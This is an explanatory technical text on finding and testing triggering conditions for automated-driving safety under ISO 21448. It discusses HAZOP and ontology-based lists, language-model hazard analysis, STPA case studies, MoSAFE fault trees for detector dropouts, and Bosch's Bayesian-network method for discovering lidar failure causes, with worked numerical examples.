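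Heavy rain is only a potential trigger until someone has measured how slippery it makes the road. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes software for this step. It runs the same test cases with and without the condition, and engineers compare the results to see whether the condition affects the function and at what threshold the effect begins.

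Expósito Jiménez and colleagues want to calculate the risk of events that remain dangerous after all reasonable improvements, based on their severity and probability of occurrence. They find the probabilities hard to obtain, because they differ between countries and may not be public, and leave the calculation to later work. ISO's beverage-can example had the same gap.

### Behaviour and interactions

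Lists that start from weather and lighting can easily omit what other road users do. Zhu's dissertation *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), written in collaboration with Volkswagen, distinguishes three types of difficult condition: the presence or absence of something in the operational design domain, a particular behaviour, and an interaction between several things. The work builds on a 2022 paper by Zhu, Philipp, Hungar and Howar.

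Engineers can build a matrix with these types on one axis and the elements of the operational design domain on the other, then go through it cell by cell. The entries below are invented.

| Element | Presence or absence | Behaviour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | A person stands on the motorway | A person crosses the road away from a crossing | A person steps out from behind a parked van |
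| Car ahead | A transporter carries other cars | The car cuts in sharply | Its spray hides a motorcycle |
| Lane marking | The marking is missing | No obvious entry | Old and new markings cross at roadworks |

An empty cell prompts the engineers to consider whether they have overlooked something, whereas a gap in a plain list is harder to notice. Zhu also proposes a fixed, machine-readable wording for each type, so that a team can create test cases from the entries and trace the results back to them. To find entries, she had experts in workshops start from a hazardous manoeuvre and look for conditions that could lead to it, working from effect to cause as in STPA. Zhu, Philipp and Howar then derived test scenarios from listed conditions and ran them with a virtual driving system.

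### Pairs and triples

Adding one event at a time keeps the cause clear, but it can miss events that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose light fog keeps the SPIDER robot from detecting the object until it is 36 m away. On a dry road, the robot needs 33 m to stop, so it still stops in time. On the wet road from the earlier calculation, it needs 38 m, but in clear air it starts to react at 40 m and also stops in time. The robot would therefore pass separate tests of fog and the wet road, but with both together it has only 36 m and hits the object at about 14 km/h.

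A list of 20 events contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. A team that runs two track tests a day needs 10 days for the single events, 95 for the pairs and 570 for the triples. With three intensities for each event, as in the Virtual Vehicle database, the 190 pairs become 1,710. The 289 entries for stereo vision would give 41,616 pairs even at a single intensity each.

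Some pairs can't occur, and engineers can give priority to pairs whose events use up the same safety margin, as rain and fog do here. They can also put many events into each test. If every event is either on or off, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four on-off combinations of every pair of the 20 events. Software testers call this combinatorial testing, and Patel and colleagues describe a method that applies it to driving scenarios but depends on expert knowledge. However, many of the eight tests would combine conditions that never occur together on a real road, and when the car failed a test, the team would still have to find out which events were responsible.

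### Lists drafted by ontologies and language models

Having experts write these lists is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to generate them automatically. One approach uses an *ontology*, a formal description of concepts and their relationships that a program can process. If the ontology states that fog is a kind of weather, that weather affects light and that lidar depends on light, the program can list fog as a possible problem for lidar without anyone entering that combination.

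*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (2022) connects the source of a disturbance to the stage of perception it influences and the effect it has there. The method produced 87 triggering conditions for a Level 3 vehicle, and eight of the 20 tested in the field led to risky behaviour. That is a useful yield for a generated list, but the same rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 67, which may include conditions that are easier to handle or harder to stage. The tests also don't show how many conditions the ontology missed. A program can combine only the concepts that someone has put into the ontology, so it can't propose a manhole cover as a trigger if nobody has entered that concept.

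More recent work has added tools, but little evidence of how their lists compare with experts' lists. Wan's master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), which had a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz, connects scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres in an ontology and generates triggering conditions from it. Wan thinks no mature method for identifying such conditions exists yet. In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (2025), Khatun, Wagner and colleagues propose using a machine-learning model to combine hazardous events with HAZOP keywords. For example, the model would combine "late" with a camera's failure to detect a lane marking during a lane change. They present this as a concept and report no experiment.

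*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with experts on a large scale, although it concerns malfunctions under ISO 26262. It collected 3,000 cases from industrial workshops in which certified engineers had analysed one fault, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. Nine language models were given the fault and the situation and asked to identify the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the risk. Another language model scored the written answers against the engineers' texts, and its scores agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 180.

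Given three examples, the models named the people at risk almost as the engineers had, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. For the causal chain from the situation to the hazardous event, no model scored above 0.20. Wu and colleagues describe the models as generally good at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with this score. In their error analysis, they found that the models left out critical details of the situation. This matters for SOTIF because a triggering event consists of such details.

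The models were also poor at rating risk. The best score was 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each integrity level equal weight. The models sometimes placed a case below every integrity level, in the class where ordinary quality management is enough, when the engineers had assigned it an integrity level. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the rate of this error from 14.9% to 41.0%. A team that used such ratings to shorten a list would drop entries that experts wanted to keep.

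Wu and colleagues scored the written answers by their similarity to the engineers' texts, so a model could lose points for naming a real hazard that the engineers had overlooked, much as it would for inventing one. Finding out whether models can extend an expert's list requires testing their additional suggestions.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to test candidate triggering conditions. AI agents write scenarios as structured files, and a simulator runs them. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint at any point during the run. This filters out invented scenarios that seem plausible but have no effect in the simulator. It may also filter out real triggers, because the simulator represents the scene with symbolic coordinates instead of realistic images. For example, low sun can impair a camera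 but doesn't change any coordinates, so the test would miss the problem unless someone had programmed its effect into the simulator.

### Retesting and completeness

If a team stores test images with its list, it can repeat the tests each time it retrains a learned component. Running 117 images through the new version takes minutes. If the new version fails on the image for entry 183, developers can look up the entry, see that it concerns fog, and check whether the old version had the same problem. To keep the test fair, they must keep the images out of the training data. Otherwise the component may pass because it has learned those particular pictures, and still fail in fog on another street.

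Completeness is harder to establish. The HAZOP grid ensures that someone has considered each of the 884 combinations, but one combination can have any number of meanings. "As well as" applied to an object's texture could suggest a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van, but only if an analyst thinks of it. Zendel and colleagues planned to add to their checklist as they learned from tests and from systems in use. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) puts the checklist at more than 1,000 entries. The additions prove that the first version was incomplete, but not how much is still missing.

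A team could try to estimate how many triggering events it has missed by having two groups build lists separately. Suppose one group finds 60 events, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second group has found two thirds of the first group's events. If it has also found two thirds of all events, there are 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70, so about five are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way.

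The calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that every event is equally easy to think of. Safety engineers who have read the same standards and use the same guide words tend to overlook the same things. If nobody in either group has seen a radar react to a metal bridge, neither list will include that event, and the large overlap between the lists will make them look almost complete.

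## Working back from a collision with a pedestrian

Engineers can start with possible causes, such as fog, wet roads or uniform textures, or they can start with the accident and work back. An analyst who has never heard of a radar reacting to a metal bridge can still ask why a car might brake for no apparent reason, and may identify the bridge as a cause that way. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method by the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson, works back from the accident.

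Leveson treats an accident as a control problem. A controller, which can be a computer or a person, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. If the feedback is misleading, the controller can give a dangerous command even though nothing has broken. This makes the method attractive for SOTIF, and ISO included a partial example in an annex to the 2022 standard. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), which examines a trajectory planner, notes that few case studies are available in industry or research. Graubohm and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig worked through a fuller example with support from Volkswagen.

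### Five steps for one hazard

The vehicle in the analysis is a Level 4 car, which drives itself without relying on a person to take over, although a remote operator can steer it. The analysis follows the four standard steps of STPA and adds a fifth for the triggering events.

| Step | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify losses and hazards | One hazard, two hazardous behaviours | The car doesn't brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane |
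| 2. Model the control structure | A diagram of controllers, sensors, actuators and the process they control | The motion controller sends commands to the actuators |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | 14, of which they analysed 12 | The motion controller gives no brake command |
| 4. Identify loss scenarios | 103, of which 55 concern SOTIF | It gives no command because the car estimates its own motion poorly |
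| 5. Describe triggering events | 18 | Low sun, rain, a dirty road |

The loss to prevent is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car comes closer to a pedestrian than an appropriate minimum distance. The hazard is this specific because many published STPA examples use hazards such as "the autopilot performs an unsafe manoeuvre", which are too vague to help the analyst much. The car can come too close either by failing to stop for someone in its lane or by steering out of the lane towards someone nearby.

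In the third step, they applied guide words to each command in the control structure. The guide words cover a controller not giving the command, giving a wrong one, giving it too early or too late, or keeping it up for too long or too short a time. This produced 14 unsafe control actions that could lead to one of the two behaviours. They set aside two that concerned mistakes by the remote operator, because such mistakes need a separate analysis.

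In the fourth step, the analysts identified 103 loss scenarios for the 12 unsafe control actions, an average of between eight and nine each. They went through STPA's general model of what can go wrong around a controller for each action, and distinguished between a pedestrian who has been in the lane for some time and one who steps into it just ahead of the car. They then removed 48 scenarios, mostly because the cause was a fault in a control unit or a communication network, which ISO 26262 covers.

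### From the missing brake command to the low sun

In the published example of a loss scenario, a car hits a pedestrian in its lane because the motion controller gives no brake command. The controller fails to brake because the car's estimate of its own motion is inadequate. For instance, if the estimated speed is too low, the controller might calculate that braking isn't necessary yet.

In another branch of the analysis, Graubohm and colleagues describe a car that reacts too late to a person in its path. They trace the delay to wrong information from the perception system and list low sun as a possible triggering event. The functional insufficiency connecting low sun to the wrong information is that the sun can blind the sensors, and the chosen sensor technology may not be robust enough to cope.

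If a sensor stays blinded by the sun until the car reaches the pedestrian, the brake command is missing rather than late. In chronological order, the sun blinds the sensor, the perception system doesn't report the pedestrian, and the motion controller therefore gives no brake command. The car keeps going, comes too close to the pedestrian and hits them.

The analysts found this chain at the concept stage, before anyone had chosen a camera, so it is a hypothesis for engineers to test. They can design the test around the two kinds of pedestrian. If the pedestrian has been standing in the lane, they can vary how long the sun blinds the sensor and how late in the approach this happens. Losing the sensor for one second at the wrong moment may be enough to cause a collision with someone who steps out from the kerb.

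Some triggering events connect to more than 40 of the 55 scenarios, and some scenarios have as many as 14 possible triggering events. A team with a coverage target should therefore count combinations of event and scenario rather than treat the result as a list of 18 items. Low sun can delay braking in one scenario and make the car leave its lane in another, and testing the first gives no information about the second. There could be up to 55 × 14 = 770 combinations to examine for this single hazard.

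### What the analysts have to supply themselves

Graubohm and colleagues stress that STPA contributes little to finding hazards. The analyst has to list them at the start, and the method then helps explain how they could arise, much as a fault tree does. The hazards of an established product may all be known, but researchers are still working out how to identify those of automated driving.

The list of hazardous behaviours is just as critical, and most published examples skip it. If the analysts forget a behaviour, they won't look for the control actions that cause it, and the analysis will miss every triggering event that leads to a collision only through that behaviour. Neither of the two Braunschweig behaviours clearly covers a stationary car that pulls away with a child just in front of the bumper. The triggering condition might be that the child is too short and too close for the sensors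 to detect. Analysts who asked only why a moving car failed to stop would not find that condition.

An analysis from cause to effect avoids this gap, but engineers must already know the condition, so Graubohm and colleagues don't regard it as an alternative. Engineers need a list of behaviours to reason backwards and a list of triggers to reason forwards. Working in each direction could help them check the list they need for the other.

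Graubohm and colleagues also found the instructions for the fourth step too vague to identify triggering events without additions. ISO's example stops at "causal factors", which mix road conditions and system weaknesses without separating the two. It also goes straight to these factors without writing out loss scenarios. They think this shortcut could severely limit the triggers an analyst finds, because it draws only on insufficiencies that are already known.

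They leave open whether anyone can adequately check how thorough an STPA has been and whether the method scales to a whole vehicle. More detailed scenarios would make it easier to think of triggers but would also slow the analysis. If ten hazards each led to as many scenarios as this one, the team would have more than 1,000 to work through before adding any detail.

### The dispute over brainstorming

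Zhu, Philipp, Hungar and Howar, who proposed a matrix for finding triggering events, criticised STPA in their 2022 paper. According to Graubohm and colleagues, they argued that STPA offers too little guidance on drawing the control structure and too little structure for deriving scenarios and causes, so the analysis becomes brainstorming that depends on chance.

Graubohm and colleagues accept that there is little guidance and that this makes STPA harder to apply, but they say it doesn't rule the method out. They consider the search for causes systematic because analysts use several sources of information to look for the triggers of a precisely described danger. They argue that the outcome isn't limited to individuals' experience and ideas, and that a team can use STPA to check and extend a list its experts have already made.

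The reply is convincing for the first four steps. Two teams with the same diagram and guide words should arrive at similar unsafe control actions, and a reviewer can see whether they skipped a combination. The reply is weaker for the fifth step. The analysis traces the collision to wrong information from perception, but an analyst needs to know that the sun dazzles cameras to suggest that low sun might be the cause. Graubohm and colleagues themselves say that the results improve when the analysts understand the system well.

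The 18 triggering events don't show whether STPA adds anything either. The analysts chose them to cover the main dimensions and kept them coarse on purpose. For wet and dirty conditions they used rain, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle, whereas ISO separates rain from sleet, hail, fog and several kinds of snow. An experienced engineer would name all four conditions without STPA. To find out whether the method adds anything, someone would have to compare one team's STPA results with another team's list from brainstorming about the same car.

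### A highway chauffeur with 81 triggering events

Graubohm and colleagues criticise several publications for presenting STPA as a way of finding hazards. One is a study for the US Department of Transportation, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020). It analyses only how a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives on divided highways, keeps to its lane and changes lanes. The analysis was done without simulation or road tests.

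They started from types of crash, such as running off the road or hitting a slower vehicle, and looked for commands that could cause them. From these unsafe control actions they derived four hazards:

- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lanes into an occupied space.
- It gets stuck between two lanes.
- It interferes with a more important safety system.

An earlier study of lane centring had already identified the first and last of these under functional safety. The other two are fairly obvious and concern lane changes, which that study didn't cover. The American result therefore doesn't refute the complaint from Braunschweig. It suggests that STPA can help a team identify hazards, but not that STPA finds any the team would otherwise miss.

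Becker and colleagues found 59 potential triggering events related to limits of the system and 22 related to human error or the controls, and proposed 126 countermeasures. They first went through the known limitations of each sensor and algorithm, then used STPA to look for further causes. To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 variables that describe a driving scenario, such as road type or the behaviour of other drivers. Many came from the codes that American analysts use to record the circumstances of fatal crashes.

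These codes helped with the behaviour of other people, which lists of weather and lighting tend to cover poorly. One code covers swerving vehicles. The highway chauffeur follows the car ahead when it can't detect the lane markings, so a swerving car could lead it out of its lane. As a countermeasure, Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the path of the car ahead with landmarks along the road. The code for crosswinds led them to ask which conditions a camera can't detect at all. For crosswinds, the system could check for a growing difference between the planned path and the car's actual path.

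The two studies deal with pedestrians very differently. One countermeasure in the American study is to keep the system from operating on roads that allow pedestrians or cyclists. This removes a whole group of scenarios, provided the car can recognise such roads. A Level 4 car in a city cannot avoid them.

The total of 81 depends on how finely the analysts divide the conditions. For example, one entry is that the camera may not detect lane markings that are small, worn or low in contrast. Becker and colleagues show how to split this entry into raised dots used as lane markings, markings after a change from asphalt to concrete, short markings at roadworks and other cases, and they leave the list open-ended. They found no clear guidance in the 2019 specification on how detailed a triggering event should be.

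The result also depends on what counts as a cause. Of the 59 entries related to the system, 35 concern its algorithms, and many of these describe a mistake without the condition that causes it. One entry is that the lane model "may incorrectly determine the edges of features". This describes a wrong output, so a test engineer who wants to provoke it still doesn't know whether to look for shadows, tar seams or tyre marks. A more useful entry from the same group is that the system mistakes skid marks for lane lines.

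Tracing entries back to hazards can go wrong too. Four of the 59 refer to a hazard H6, although the final list ends at H4. Becker and colleagues first considered two more hazards but later reclassified them as triggering events, so these references are probably left over from the earlier version. A reader can spot this in a study of 81 entries, but in a full vehicle programme such a leftover could hide that the right hazard has no assigned countermeasure.

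Becker and colleagues say that their triggering events are not a complete set. The practitioners they interviewed also thought it unlikely that engineers would ever identify every unknown unsafe scenario. Neither study provides a way to estimate how many are missing. Analysts would know to keep looking if a scenario had no triggering events listed, but they can't tell from the table whether a scenario with 14 is missing another. The methods can add events to a team's list, but a statistical target still requires data from the road or a simulator.

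### How long a detector may fail

The chain with the low sun doesn't include how long the sun has to blind the sensor before the car can no longer stop. Engineers can work this out with MoSAFE, a variant of fault tree analysis for driving systems that mix ordinary software with neural networks. MoSAFE replaces the single events of an ordinary fault tree, such as "the detector misses the vehicle", with patterns over time, because missing something in one camera frame rarely does any harm if the detector finds it in the next.

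In the worked example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h (15 m/s). It brakes gently, at 1 m/s², and aims to stop 5 m short of the vehicle. If the detector loses the vehicle, the car treats the road as clear and accelerates at 1 m/s². Once the detector finds the vehicle again, the car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

The shortest interruption that can cause a collision lasts 1.97 seconds and begins late in the approach, when the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) and is 8.2 m from the vehicle. If the car accelerates for those 1.97 seconds, it covers 6.9 m and reaches 4.5 m/s. Full braking then takes another 1.3 m, and the car just touches the vehicle.

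| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3 |

The classes run from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening ones. They apply to people wearing seat belts in the front of the approaching car. They would be far too lenient for a pedestrian standing in the road, and the team would have to treat 1.97 seconds as the limit for any serious injury.

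Several short interruptions are never worse than a single one of the same total length at the worst moment. In one calculation, interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds led to an impact at 22 km/h, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds could cause an impact at the same speed. The analyst can therefore add up the lengths of the interruptions and ignore when they occur. This simplifies the analysis but classifies some harmless sequences as dangerous.

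The analyst then works backwards through the software. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, reports nothing ahead. The tracker keeps an object in memory for a while, so it loses the vehicle only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. The tracker can therefore make up for some of the detector's misses, and it never adds any. At ten frames per second, the approach takes 150 frames, and the vehicle is safe as long as the detector misses it in fewer than 19 of them.

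This requirement is much better than an average error rate, which would give the same score to two detectors that each miss 10% of all frames, even if only one of them causes collisions. One detector might miss 15 scattered frames in every approach and never cause a collision. The other might detect the obstacle in every frame of nine approaches out of ten, but miss it in every frame of the tenth, so that the car hits it without braking.

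MoSAFE tests its analysis on real driving software in a detailed simulator. The simulated car needs only 56 frames to stop, and the analysis predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. The tests suppressed detections for longer than that, at the worst moment, and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because the real software accelerated less than the model assumed.

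They then proposed limiting how often the detector misses 24 or more frames out of 56. The calculation guarantees safety only up to 16 missed frames, so the evidence for 17 to 23 comes from the simulator. By the stopping rule from the false-braking example, 100 runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 3% in such cases. To keep the guarantee, a team would have to limit how often the detector misses 17 or more frames, which is a stricter requirement.

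### Several errors at once

The tree needs more branches when other errors can also weaken the braking. One such error is the poor estimate of the car's own motion in the Braunschweig example. The braking a car needs rises with the square of its speed, so if it underestimates its speed by 29%, it brakes half as hard as it should. In the MoSAFE example, this error alone would be harmless, because the car corrects itself as it gets closer and stops less than 2 m beyond its target, within the 5 m margin. A larger error, or the same one together with missed frames, could use up the margin.

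Either error can cause the collision, so an OR gate joins them and the analyst can add their probabilities. If dangerous runs of missed frames occur in 1 in 100,000 approaches and dangerous speed errors in 1 in 200,000 (both figures are invented), the braking is dangerous in about 1.5 in 100,000.

Two sensors that back each other up need an AND gate, because both have to fail. Suppose a camera and a lidar each lose the vehicle for too long in 1 of 1,000 approaches. If the failures were independent, both would fail together in 1 of 1,000,000. But if every failure of either sensor happens in the same thick fog, they fail together in 1 of 1,000. Triggering events often affect both sensors, so engineers can't simply multiply the probabilities. MoSAFE suggests defining a joint error pattern for such sensors, so that a team can measure its frequency directly.

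### Where the backward reasoning stops

Engineers can trace a dangerous command back through the planner and the tracker because they know the rules these parts follow. For each wrong output, they can determine which inputs would produce it, or at least a somewhat larger set that is sure to include them. When they reach the detector, they know exactly which of its outputs are dangerous. But the detector is a neural network whose inputs are images or laser scans, and nobody has a usable description of which ones will make it miss a vehicle in 19 frames.

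Examining failures afterwards doesn't always reveal their cause. A network may miss a vehicle because of what is next to it, noise in the image or some overall appearance that is hard to describe. To prove that low sun caused a miss, engineers would need a second image that differs only in the sun's position, but moving the sun also changes the shadows, colours and reflections. They may be able to show that misses are more frequent when the sun is low, which is useful but doesn't explain any particular miss.

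MoSAFE concludes that identifying triggering conditions, as ISO asks, may be neither feasible nor necessary for a neural network. It proposes dividing the operating conditions into groups by road, weather, vehicle type and so on, and measuring how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each. A list of known triggers then helps the team choose the groups and the test data. This is inductive analysis, with a statistical target for each group. To show at 95% confidence that the pattern occurs in fewer than 1 of 10,000 approaches in fog, a team needs about 30,000 independent approaches in fog without any occurrence.

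The average for a group can still obscure an unlisted trigger, such as the metal bridge in the false-braking example. If the detector fails only on tankers with mirrored bodies, and the team has grouped its data by weather and road type, the backward analysis can't show that tankers need their own group.

Working back from a collision also requires parts whose outputs engineers can interpret. Some newer driving systems consist almost entirely of neural networks, which pass each other long rows of numbers instead of a list of objects with positions and speeds. The analyst can still calculate that a 1.97-second interruption of the braking is dangerous, but can't trace its cause back past the brake command, because these systems have no tracker with known rules to reason through.

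## Finding unlisted triggering events in recorded data

Recordings may contain clues to a trigger nobody has listed, such as mirrored tankers, because the detector will have missed some of them in plain view, on a dry road in good light. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a statistical test to pick out scenes with such unexplained misses, then has experts identify what is unusual about them. The researchers developed the method at the German supplier Bosch and tried it on a lidar system that detects cars.

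### A network of known conditions

The method starts with expert knowledge. Two lidar specialists expected the system to miss more cars when another object blocks the view (occlusion), when a car is partly outside the sensor's field of view (truncation) or when the road causes reflections. They expected the weather to affect detection indirectly, by changing the road surface and the light, which affect the reflections.

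They drew these relationships as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each condition to whatever it influences. Each of its seven boxes has a table of probabilities. The table for missed cars has a row for every combination of occlusion (four levels), truncation (yes or no) and reflection (yes or no), which makes 16 rows. Software fills in each row by counting:

probability of a miss = missed cars with this combination / all cars with this combination

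As an invented example, suppose the recordings contain 400 largely hidden cars without truncation or reflection, and the lidar missed 300 of them. The estimate for that row is then 75%. The estimate is not adjusted for small samples, so for a row with only two cars it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Software can also try to work out the diagram's arrows from the data. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer decided against this in an earlier paper, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023), because the number of possible diagrams grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and several diagrams can fit the same data. Experts can also suggest a condition that nobody has labelled yet, whereas software can only connect those already in the data.

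The recordings come from a car with four lidars on the corners of its roof, driven mostly on European highways. Labelled boxes show where other cars were, and a box with no detection close to it counts as a miss. Adee and colleagues ignored cars more than 140 m away along one axis or 50 m along the other, because they had trained the detector only within these limits. The size of the dataset is unclear, because they put it at around 20,000 instances but their figures for highways and urban roads add up to 200,508.

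### Picking out the least probable 5%

Adee and colleagues split the data at random, using 80% to fill in the tables and 20% for testing. For each car in the test data, they looked up the network's probability for the outcome and compared it with the outcomes in the training data.

An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 cars and occlusion is the only condition in the network.

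| Car | Outcome | Number of cars | Probability of the outcome | Score per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | Missed | 160 | 2% | 1 |
| Largely hidden | Detected | 800 | 40% | 0.42 |
| Largely hidden | Missed | 1,200 | 60% | 0 |
| Fully visible | Detected | 7,840 | 98% | 0 |

The threshold is 5%, which here means the 500 cars with the least probable outcomes. All 160 fully visible cars that the lidar missed are among them. This leaves room for 340 of the 800 hidden cars that it detected. Since all 800 outcomes are equally improbable, each gets a score of 340/800, or about 0.42. (The published formula adds 1 to some of the counts, which makes practically no difference here.)

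Each car in the test data gets the score from the matching row. The analyst adds up the scores in a scene and selects the scene if the total exceeds 5% of the number of cars. For a scene with 20 cars, the limit is 1. If all 20 are fully visible on a crowded highway and the lidar misses 10 of them, the total is 10, and the analyst sends the scene to the experts.

An expert notices the heavy traffic and suggests traffic density as a triggering event. The team labels the recordings by traffic density, adds an arrow from traffic density to missed cars and fills in the tables again. Suppose 200 of the fully visible cars in the training data were in dense traffic, and the lidar missed 100 of them. A miss under these conditions now has a probability of 50% and is no longer among the 500 least probable outcomes. The crowded scene's score falls from 10 to 0, so the analyst no longer selects it.

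### Traffic density, trailers and labelling errors

In the Bosch data, the test selected an average of 3.68% of the test scenes. Adee and colleagues repeated the random division several times and gave the experts the cases with the most selected scenes. For missed cars, there were 62 scenes, and the experts suggested explanations for 33. Adee and colleagues classify the 29 unexplained scenes as acceptable random occurrences, but acknowledge that they may contain triggering events the experts didn't recognise.

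The experts named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Other suggestions included lanes at a different height and construction work. In eight cases they suspected an error in the labelled boxes. Such an error isn't a triggering event, because the lidar may have been right and the label wrong. Finding it is still useful, since every figure in the network depends on the labels.

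Adee and colleagues tested three of the suggestions and also tried removing truncation from the network. They measured the change in the number of selected scenes.

| Change to the network | Change in selected scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences missed cars | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
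| Type of road influences missed cars | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity influences missed cars | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation has no influence | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for road type is inconclusive because only 863 of the 200,508 data points came from urban roads. Cars on trailers were not tested because nobody had labelled them. Vehicle dimensions were not tested either, although the experts had named them as often as traffic density and the labelled boxes should contain each car's size.

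Cars on a trailer would be a more useful entry on a list of triggering events than traffic density. A test engineer can hire a car transporter and drive behind it, but "dense traffic" doesn't specify what to reproduce. The direct effect of traffic density on missed cars is more interesting than the expected finding that cars in dense traffic hide one another, because the network already accounts for occlusion. One possible explanation is that the four levels of occlusion are too coarse. A car labelled "largely occluded" may be harder to see in a traffic jam than on an open road.

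### False finds and the measure of fit

The number of selected scenes can fall without the network fitting the data better. In the invented example, adding traffic density leaves only 60 missed cars among the 500 least probable outcomes. The other 440 are hidden cars that the lidar detected, which raises the score of every such car from 0.42 to 0.55. The total for a scene with 20 cars, two of them hidden but detected, rises from 0.85 to 1.10. The analyst now selects this scene, although nothing in it has changed and the lidar did better than expected.

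This happens because the average score stays at 5% whatever conditions the network contains, provided the training and test data are alike. The number of selected scenes depends on how the scores are distributed among them, and it could rise when the network improves. A more direct check would compare the probabilities that the old and new networks assign to the outcomes in fresh recordings.

The probability of selecting a scene by chance can also be higher than the 5% threshold. For a scene with ten cars, the limit is 0.5, so one missed car in plain view is enough to select the scene. If each car has a 1.6% chance of being missed in plain view, as in the example before the team added traffic density, about 15% of ten-car scenes will contain at least one such car by chance.

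Testing many suggested conditions makes false positives more likely. The formal rule counts any fall in the number of selected scenes as support for a new condition. A condition with no influence could produce a small fall about half the time, so a team that tried 40 such conditions might see 20 of them pass. The experts would then have to reject those 20, just as they did not accept road type after a fall of 4.2%. Confirming each new condition on recordings from other drives would be safer.

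A random division of the same recordings is a weaker check, because the training and test data come from the same places and times. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, warns that this makes the results look more accurate than they are. It also conflicts with the method's assumption that the training data contain no scenes of the rare kind. If the recordings include ten scenes with car transporters, a random 80/20 division puts about eight of them in the training data.

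The experts can also wrongly identify triggering events, since they look only at the selected scenes. They named traffic density 20 times for 33 scenes, but this is weak evidence if 60% of all scenes on these highways show dense traffic. The team could check this by mixing in ordinary scenes without telling the experts which are which. If an expert names traffic density just as often for the ordinary scenes, the answers reflect how common dense traffic is on these highways rather than what caused the misses.

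Adee and colleagues consider stopping the search when the number of selected scenes falls below some limit, but concede that the network might still be incomplete. The method also counts missed cars rather than hazardous behaviour, so the limit isn't a statistical target. A car the lidar misses for one frame at 130 m counts as much as one it misses just ahead. To derive a rate of dangerous braking failures from these misses, a team would need a further analysis, such as MoSAFE's calculation of how many consecutive misses a car can tolerate.

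### Automatic groups and descriptions

Experts can look through 62 scenes, but a test fleet may produce many thousands of misses. Software can sort them first, at least for camera images. A model trained on captioned pictures converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together and near sentences that describe them. The software then clusters the pictures in which the detector failed. For each cluster, it looks for a sentence, such as "a car on a trailer", that matches these pictures better than those in which the detector succeeded.

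Researchers can test such software by planting errors. For example, they could remove almost all cars on trailers from a detector's training data, check that the detector now fails on such cars, and see whether the software identifies the group. If the software finds 12 of 20 planted errors, its *recall* is 60% (invented figures).

The researchers have to know what to remove, so this recall applies only to groups they could name beforehand. It may be much lower for triggering events that nobody has thought of. The available sentences also limit what the software can describe. If none mentions mirrored bodywork, the software may describe a cluster of mirrored tankers as "lorries on a sunny day", and engineers could spend weeks testing the wrong condition.

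For a lidar, the team would have to group camera pictures taken at the same moment as the scans, because captions usually describe photographs rather than laser scans. The descriptions would then omit anything that affects the laser but is invisible to the camera. An accurate description can also fit more than one cause. For example, cars on a trailer are close together, high above the road and partly behind metal struts, and each of these could explain why the detector misses them.

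### Separating the effects of traffic and occlusion

The same problem arises with traffic density, since cars hide each other more often when there are many of them. To measure the effect of occlusion, an engineer has to separate it from the effect of traffic density.

Adee uses the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish how often the lidar misses cars that happen to be largely hidden from how often it would miss a car if someone deliberately hid the car, whatever the traffic. Pearl calls a deliberate change like this an *intervention*. For one patch of 20 by 10 m, about 60 m from the test car, the first rate was 79% and the second was 95%.

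Invented figures can show how such a gap arises. Suppose that 80% of the hidden cars in this patch were in dense traffic, where the lidar missed 74% of them, and 20% were in light traffic, where it missed 99%. Overall, the lidar missed 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 99% = 79% of the hidden cars. But if only 16% of all cars recorded there were in dense traffic, then hiding cars at random would cause the lidar to miss 0.16 × 74% + 0.84 × 99% = 95% of them.

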